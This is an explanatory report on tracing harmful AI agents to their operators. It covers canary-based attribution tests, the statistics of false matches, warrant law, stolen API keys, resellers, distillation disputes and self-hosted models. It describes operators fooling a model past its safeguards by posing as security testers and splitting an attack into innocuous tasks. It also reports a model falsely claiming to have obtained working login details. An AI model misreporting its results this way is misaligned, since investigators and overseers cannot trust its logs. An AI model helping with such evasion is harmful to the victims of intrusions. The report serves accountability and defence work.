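Requiring only one canary to match would lead to far too many people being accused, while requiring all five would miss the right session 40% of the time. *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small follow-up experiment with 200 synthetic chats, suggests that planting an extra canary works better than requiring every canary to survive. After a model paraphrased the chats, requiring both of two canaries found 47.5% of them, while requiring any two of three found 78.5%. Neither rule matched any of 200 unmarked chats, but that sample is too small to exclude a false-positive rate of 1%.

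The formula underestimates false matches because real patterns tend to occur together. A writer who cites regulators probably also gives precise figures, just as people who wrote about agorism tended to mention Samuel Konkin. In one configuration of the hacking tests by Chocron and colleagues, the classifier detected an average of 6.3 of its 28 patterns in unmarked sessions. If patterns occurred independently at that rate, a rule of five out of seven would wrongly match about 0.8% of unmarked sessions, but the measured rate was 3.8%.

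### Results in three settings

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries of meaning on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. With five canaries and no attempt to remove them, they recovered between 96.4% and 96.9% of marked sessions in all three settings, but the false-positive rates varied much more.

| Setting | Test material | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked synthetic conversations | 1.5% |
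| Web | A sample of 10,000 real English-language pages from the Common Crawl archive | 10.6% |
| Hacking | An agent attacking 15 purpose-built websites, compared with 150 unmarked sessions | 3.6% |

The web patterns were mostly types of site, such as a charity, a local business or a hobby page. A model rewrote each page to resemble the chosen types. Many real pages belong to charities and local businesses anyway, which probably helps explain why this setting had the most false matches.

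In the hacking exercises, the agent searched each website for a hidden code. These tests are the closest to a real incident because the agent chose its own actions, but they are also the smallest. A false-positive rate of 3.6% in 150 sessions means only five or six false matches, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 2% to almost 8%. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how each setting performed. With seven canaries, the strictest setting found 72% of marked sessions at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the one they chose found all of them at 3.8%.

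They also discarded a marked website if the classifier could not detect any of its canaries, which removed some likely failures from the results. An authority could make the same check before using a canary, but only if the vendor shared its classifier.

The conversation test was by far the largest, but it was artificial. A small, seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the conversations and inserted the canaries, and the classifier used the same model's internal signals. Real customers write in more varied ways, and a frontier model might process the patterns differently. Chocron and colleagues want future tests to use different families of models for these jobs.

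Some of the apparent success may also come from length, because the comparisons did not match marked sessions with unmarked ones of the same length. Inserting a canary usually adds text, and a longer text gives the classifier more to react to. Chocron and colleagues found that forum threads, which were longer than chats, contained more accidental matches.

Chocron and colleagues also tested software that rewrote incoming text to remove canaries. When the software was given the kinds of canary in use, it sharply reduced recovery in conversation. Removing canaries also lowered the agent's performance, because some of the removed material was useful, and they see this loss as the protocol's main protection. The evidence for the loss is uneven. Even with no rewriting, the hacking agent solved 46% of the challenges without canaries, 50% with three and 21% with five, so some of the differences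 between conditions must be due to chance.

### How many innocent sessions match

A vendor would apply the test to every session in the window, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many false matches. Suppose, for illustration, that the window contains 10,000 unrelated conversations and the one investigators want. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, which Chocron and colleagues measured for conversation, about 150 of the unrelated conversations would match.

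They also report a stricter setting, in which the authority plants nine canaries and the vendor must find six. This recovers 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matches 0.2% of unmarked ones. About 20 innocent sessions then match. The chance that a given match is right is roughly:

R ÷ (R + N × f)

R is the recovery rate, N is the number of unrelated sessions and f is the false-positive rate. Here the formula gives 0.79 ÷ (0.79 + 20), or about 4%.

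The police can run a second test by sending another reply with a new set of canaries, and the vendor then keeps only the sessions that match both times. If the errors in the two tests are independent, the expected number of innocent sessions that match falls from 20 to 0.04.

| Test | Innocent sessions expected to match | Chance of finding the right session | Chance that a given match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
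| Five canaries | 150 | About 96% | 0.6% |
| Six of nine canaries | 20 | 79% | 4% |
| Six of nine, twice | 0.04 | 62% | 94% |

The 94% figure depends heavily on the two tests being independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. A customer who wrote long, formal messages during the first test will probably write them during the second. If one in five of the sessions that wrongly matched the first time matched again, four wrong matches would remain, and a given match would have only about a 13% chance of being right. Choosing new patterns for the second test should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

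The vendor can also compare the text its model produced in each matching session with the emails the manager received. An innocent customer's session is very unlikely to contain 300 threats to the manager's hotel. This comparison uses evidence that played no part in the canary test, though it would be harder if the operator's software reworded the emails before sending them.

The search window may also contain far more than 10,000 sessions. Pfefferkorn put ChatGPT's users at about 800 million in October 2025. If each of them started one conversation a week, spread evenly, about 79,000 would begin every minute. A ten-minute search would then cover almost 800,000 conversations and wrongly match about 1,600 at the stricter setting. A vendor could exclude ordinary chats and search only the accounts that run agents, if it could tell the two apart.

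The police also do not know which vendor to ask. If they asked five vendors with 10,000 sessions each, about 100 innocent sessions would match at the stricter setting, and any given match would have less than a 1% chance of being the right one. If the operator ran the model on their own machine, every match would be wrong.

A match on canaries of meaning is therefore a lead, like the Gmail address in Ross Ulbricht's job advertisement. Chocron and colleagues compare the protocol to systems that flag possible break-ins for staff to examine, and do not intend it to trigger automatic penalties.

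### Who may ask for a search

Chocron and colleagues recognise that people could misuse the protocol to unmask, watch or punish operators who had done nothing wrong. They ask for five safeguards:

- Only bodies with a legitimate role in the case may make requests.
- Each request must follow a clear policy and legal process.
- The vendor must be able to verify who is asking.
- Someone must log every request so that others can audit it.
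- The vendor must review the result before it discloses a name or acts against an account.

They do not specify which bodies should qualify. The police are the obvious choice for crimes. A national cybersecurity agency could handle cases like a faulty agent that overloads a website, where the victim mainly wants the agent to stop. The vendor could then warn the operator without revealing the operator's identity to anyone. A private company is a riskier choice, because it might want to unmask a critic or a competitor's agent.

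The protocol also assumes that the vendor is honest and does not tip off the operator. Chocron and colleagues argue that a dishonest vendor would risk legal trouble and damage to its reputation. Those risks may be enough to keep a vendor honest when the operator is an ordinary customer, but when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, the vendor and the operator were the same company. In such cases, an outside auditor should run the search.

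The safest way for US police to get a vendor's logs is with a warrant. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that prompts and responses are the contents of communications under the Stored Communications Act, so the government needs a warrant to get them. The application for the OpenAI warrant cited that law, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent who applied may have copied the citation from a template.

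OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2025) also requires a subpoena, court order, warrant or equivalent before the company discloses user data to US authorities, except in emergencies. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI requires a warrant or equivalent for the content of conversations. Customers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with an Irish company under Irish law. Police with only a canary would not know where the account holder lived, so they could not be sure which country's rules applied.

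A warrant is harder to justify when the police cannot name an account. Pfefferkorn uses the term "reverse prompt warrant" for an order to identify who entered a given prompt. The ChatGPT warrant was narrow enough to point to one user, but a search for canaries of meaning could return 20 innocent customers. OpenAI's policy requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue".

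The closest Supreme Court ruling, the *Chatrie* decision on geofence warrants, leaves the main issue open. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, the justices left lower courts to decide whether the police had shown probable cause and described their target precisely enough. Judges will have to decide both questions for a canary search too. A 4% chance that a match is right is hardly a "fair probability," so a judge should ask how many sessions the vendor searched and how often the test is wrong.

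Easy approval could also lead to many more requests. Pfefferkorn recounts that once Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. A model vendor could do the same with its logs, and canary searches would then stop working unless a law required the vendor to keep searchable records.

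Lawmakers could reduce the risk to innocent customers by splitting each request into two stages. The authority would first get an order for the search, and the vendor would report only how many sessions matched. The vendor would release a name only after further checks had narrowed the matches to one account and a judge had approved the disclosure. In the hotel example, the police would at first learn only that about 21 sessions had matched. The 20 or so innocent customers would stay anonymous while the vendor compared the sessions with the manager's emails.

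## Where identification fails against careful actors

A successful canary search identifies a vendor account. Someone who expects an investigation will try to avoid having one, or to use one that leads to somebody else.

### Models on the operator's own machines

When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no vendor logs the model's calls, which breaks the link between the agent's act and an account. Chocron and colleagues exclude these agents from their protocol.

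Victims usually can't tell when an agent is running on its operator's own model. OpenAI's records eventually showed who had broken into Hugging Face. If the intruders had been running their own model, the traffic might have looked much the same, and Hugging Face could have spent weeks asking vendors for a log that none of them had.

The rest of the evidence remains, because the agent still needs a network connection and accounts on the services it uses, and its operator may be renting computers. Police need some other lead to find the machine, but if they find it, it may hold the model, the instructions and a fuller log than a vendor would have kept.

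Identity checks by cloud providers would reach only operators who rent computers from them, and nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Services could still refuse agents without credentials, which would identify operators when their agents connect but also exclude many honest users.

There are few well-documented cases of serious misuse of self-hosted models. Their scarcity is weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because many of the detailed accounts of misuse come from vendors, who cannot see what people do with self-hosted models.

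### How long vendor logs will cover serious misuse

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. For roughly that long after a hosted model gains a new ability, vendors' logs cover everyone who uses that ability. After that, an operator can download a model with the same ability.

The suspected state-sponsored group used Claude Code in September 2025. The models it used are now more than a year old, so open-weight models of similar general ability probably exist. A group with the same skills could probably attempt a similar campaign today without a vendor.

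Attackers also don't always need the best model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and none of the break-ins involved Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest models. Those models have extra safeguards, so some attackers may have wanted to use them but couldn't. Attackers still broke into dozens of organisations with weaker models.

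Running a large model without a vendor, however, requires expensive hardware and someone who can maintain it. Chocron and colleagues argue that malicious operators use vendors for convenience and better models, as everyone else does. Vendor logs should therefore keep covering the newest abilities and the operators who value convenience, but they will probably cover less of any particular kind of attack over time.

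### Stolen access

When a thief uses someone else's API key, the vendor's records may be complete and accurate but still identify the key's owner instead of the thief. Anthropic lists this concealment as one of three benefits of a stolen key to a thief, along with its resale value and free computing.

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, and the attacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Anthropic counted 42 targets, at least 14 of which the attacker had broken into, but published no name. An investigator who relied on the account records would have gone to the keys' owners, much as Jared Der-Yeghiayan went after Mark Karpeles because of a server that Karpeles had rented to someone else.

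Microsoft got further in a similar case by using other evidence. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people over a scheme that used stolen customer keys to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, which hosts OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group altered what the models would do and resold access to people who made sexual images of celebrities. Azure customers must give accurate names and contact details, but the details on these accounts belonged to the customers whose keys the group had stolen.

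By 27 February 2025, Microsoft had named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal cases. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) links the four to the tools behind the scheme, such as software and relay servers that passed on customers' requests. It names none of the seven alleged users. Microsoft knew four of them by alias and gave only an apparent country of residence for the other three.

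The suppliers were probably easier to identify because customers had to be able to find them. They kept a website and public code pages, much as Silk Road's founder had to advertise. After a court let Microsoft seize the website, members of the group began to blame one another, and some suspected members sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers. An anonymous forum user wrote that one of the four, "Fiz", had leaked a real name on two code-sharing sites. Microsoft does not say whether this was its lead. Its claims are also allegations in a civil suit, and naming a defendant requires far less evidence than a conviction.

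Stricter identity checks at sign-up would not have helped, because the rightful customers had already given their details. It would help more if vendors logged the network address behind each call and customers had to report stolen keys quickly. An investigator could then separate the thief's requests from the owner's, and would have a reason not to suspect the owner.

### False names and resellers

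Much of the evidence about false accounts comes from a dispute over distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying abilities from Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which an honest developer could easily make.

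Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with other customers' requests.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which the US government made similar accusations. Lawfare doubted that the government's plan would worry the Chinese companies much. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies and alleged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

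The three agencies describe several ways in which the companies' access was hard to trace:

- Unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations" got around the vendors' ban on customers in China.
- Aggregators, which offer many vendors' models through one service, automatically hid details about the user.
- Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions that their companies had bought in bulk.

In each case the vendor sees an account but not the person using it. The travel company also hides Mina from its vendor this way, but it has no particular reason to protect her, whereas a transfer station would lose its business if it exposed its customers.

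Anthropic said it had traced each campaign to a company with "high confidence", even though the accounts used false names. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests, and request metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic published neither the data nor the researchers' names. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also got around its access restrictions. This provides some corroboration, though OpenAI has the same commercial interest.

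The agencies' advisory contains at least one mistake about dates. It says DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a good reason to want to see the underlying evidence.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but called on the United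 States not to make "unfounded accusations".

Neither reply, as reported, addressed the fraudulent accounts. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the dispute is partly about how the companies got access. Account records could help settle that question.

Lawmakers could require resellers to identify their customers, as the US cloud proposal would have done. Legitimate resellers would probably comply, but transfer stations probably wouldn't, since they already ignore the vendors' terms. The agencies' advice to compare activity across vendors, cloud providers and aggregators is more promising for transfer stations, because a company that spreads its requests over several vendors may look ordinary to each one.

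Resellers can also send an investigator to the wrong vendor. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, while the group's software stole their login details. A customer who believed they had used Claude and told police so would have sent investigators to Anthropic, which would have had no record of the conversation.

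Even a genuine identity document may lead to the wrong person. Another criminal in Anthropic's report tricked people into completing real identity checks and then took over their verified sessions. Anthropic does not say that these were a model vendor's checks. Any business that relied on such a check would hold a victim's real name and valid document.

### Vendors and states that do not cooperate

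The espionage campaign of September 2025 shows how much a cooperative vendor can learn without publicly identifying anyone. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of intrusions succeeded. Over ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

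Anthropic could see what the operators had told Claude. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. People mainly chose the targets, approved the attacks and decided which data to take.

The company could not see what the group did without Claude. Its logs were also an unreliable guide to what had happened, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. An investigator would have to check such claims against the victims' records.

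Anthropic did not name any person or say which agency or company the operators worked for. It also did not explain publicly how it had concluded that they were Chinese or state-sponsored. Its 2026 report describes the campaign slightly more cautiously, as "suspected state-sponsored".

A name might not have led to a trial anyway. In a later espionage case, Anthropic identified two operators as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. Anthropic apparently knew a lot about them, though it published neither name. But a US court cannot make a Chinese university hand over its records, and China does not extradite its own citizens.

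In such cases, a court cannot hold the named person responsible. A government can still use the vendor's logs and the victims' evidence for sanctions or public accusations, which don't require a conviction. Only an agreement between the states could make the person answerable in court. The Chinese commerce ministry said it was willing to discuss AI in a planned dialogue between the two governments, but that falls far short of agreeing to exchange evidence about suspects.

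A vendor can also refuse to help, or warn its customer about the search, and a transfer station would have good reason to do both. A court can compel a vendor in its jurisdiction to hand over records, but an investigator may get nothing from a vendor abroad unless the local authorities help.

### Expired records

When a log expires, investigators lose their proof of the link it recorded. The US agencies published their advisory in September 2026 but dated DeepSeek's copying from late 2024. A vendor that kept logs for only six months, and had noticed nothing earlier, would by then have lost its logs from before March 2026. Anthropic could see more of MiniMax's campaign because it detected the copying while the campaign was still running.

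Even if one party keeps few records, another party's may survive. The FBI kept almost no record of how it had found Silk Road's server, but Ulbricht's lawyers could still check the FBI's account against the server's files. Similarly, when an AI agent causes harm, the victim, the email provider or the payment firm may have records that outlast the vendor's.

Minimum retention periods and faster requests would help. Under the US Stored Communications Act, the government can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while investigators seek a court order, and can extend this by another 90 days. But investigators have to know which provider to ask, and the request can't recover records the provider has already deleted.

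### Are identity checks worth the trouble?

Critics of identity checks say that they burden honest people and miss dangerous ones. ITIF took a similar view when it predicted that the US cloud proposal would be ineffective. Supporters reply that checks make misuse harder, catch the careless majority and force careful actors to take extra steps, any of which could expose them.

| Type of actor | Case | What hid the actor | How far public attribution got |
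|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed spies | Espionage through Claude Code, 2025 | Not disclosed | A country and a suspected sponsor |
| Companies | Copying of American models | Fraudulent accounts and resellers | Six companies |
| Criminal suppliers | Microsoft's lawsuit | Stolen keys and aliases | Four named people |
| Their customers | Microsoft's lawsuit | The suppliers' relay servers and stolen keys | Aliases or countries |
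| Lone hacktivist | Attacks on European politics, 2026 | Stolen keys | A language |
| Private individual | MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh | Accounts with no real name | An anonymous message |

There is no evidence that a sign-up check identified anyone in these cases. That supports the critics, as do the 24,000 fraudulent accounts and the experiments in which many firms offered untraceable companies. But the cases are not a fair sample. Anthropic chose the ones in its 2026 report because they were notable or novel, and a vendor is unlikely to publish a report about a customer who misused an account registered in their own name.

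The best evidence that checks make abuse harder comes from outside AI. A criminal service that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest sold certificates that made malicious software look trustworthy. According to internetcases, a law blog, Microsoft alleged that two of the people involved had created more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to get the certificates. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes how the service, under pressure from Microsoft, moved to rented virtual machines and then tried to switch to another company's certificates.

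The criminals evidently had to spend time and effort dealing with the pressure. However, they could look for a less strict supplier, so a check at one vendor may just move the problem to another. Microsoft's complaint also listed all four defendants as John Does, so the pressure had not yet revealed their names.

It is less clear that identity checks catch a careless majority. Anthropic analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, so it does notice many attackers. But noticing an attack takes monitoring, whatever name is on the account, and a ban doesn't identify anyone. Nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed, and the same selection effect makes Silk Road's successors hard to count.

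The argument about extra chances to slip is stronger, at least for large operations. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each false account has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing something real, such as a payment card. If the slips are independent, someone with 100 accounts has about a 10% chance of making at least one. With 1,000 accounts the chance is 63%, and with 20,000 a slip is practically certain. Real slips are probably not independent, since the same software may set up every account the same way, and a mistake could then appear in all the accounts or in none.

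The shared payment methods that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek fit this pattern. A private person who wants one agent to publish one cruel article needs only one account, so the check adds very little to their risk of exposure. Identity checks are therefore most useful against operations that need many accounts, if vendors look for connections between those accounts. They are least useful in cases like Shambaugh's, where the harm is small and easy to cause.

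This is another reason to make checks stricter as spending rises and when several accounts appear to belong together. Stricter checks would not help against stolen keys or self-hosted models.

### Fewer slips or more traces

AI agents could help people avoid some of the mistakes that reveal their identities. Ross Ulbricht exposed his name while hiring a developer, a task he could now give to an agent. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents registered web addresses, sent deceptive emails and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it. The people involved mainly adjusted the agents' instructions, so they had fewer chances to reveal who they were.

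Agents also make skill a weaker clue to identity. Anthropic no longer considers the sophistication of an attack a reliable sign of who is behind it. The French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone, built a search engine for stolen personal data with tens of millions of entries. A few years ago, an investigator might reasonably have attributed it to a team.

But agents leave a lot of evidence. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude automatically kept organised notes on the systems it had found, the login details it had collected and the progress of each attack. In a separate case, Anthropic linked about 70 fake news websites to a single account and traced them to a French advertising agency. The sites looked independent, but they used the same hosting.

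Automation does not prevent human carelessness either. One criminal ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, but left the address of one of the system's servers and several of its access codes inside a victim's network.

Whether agents help investigators or operators probably depends on who holds these traces. If a vendor hosts the model, it has a copy of much of what the agent read and wrote, and an investigator may be able to get it with a warrant. If the operator hosts the model, the notes may exist only on the operator's machine, and police can read them only after finding that machine through a payment, a network address or an ordinary mistake.
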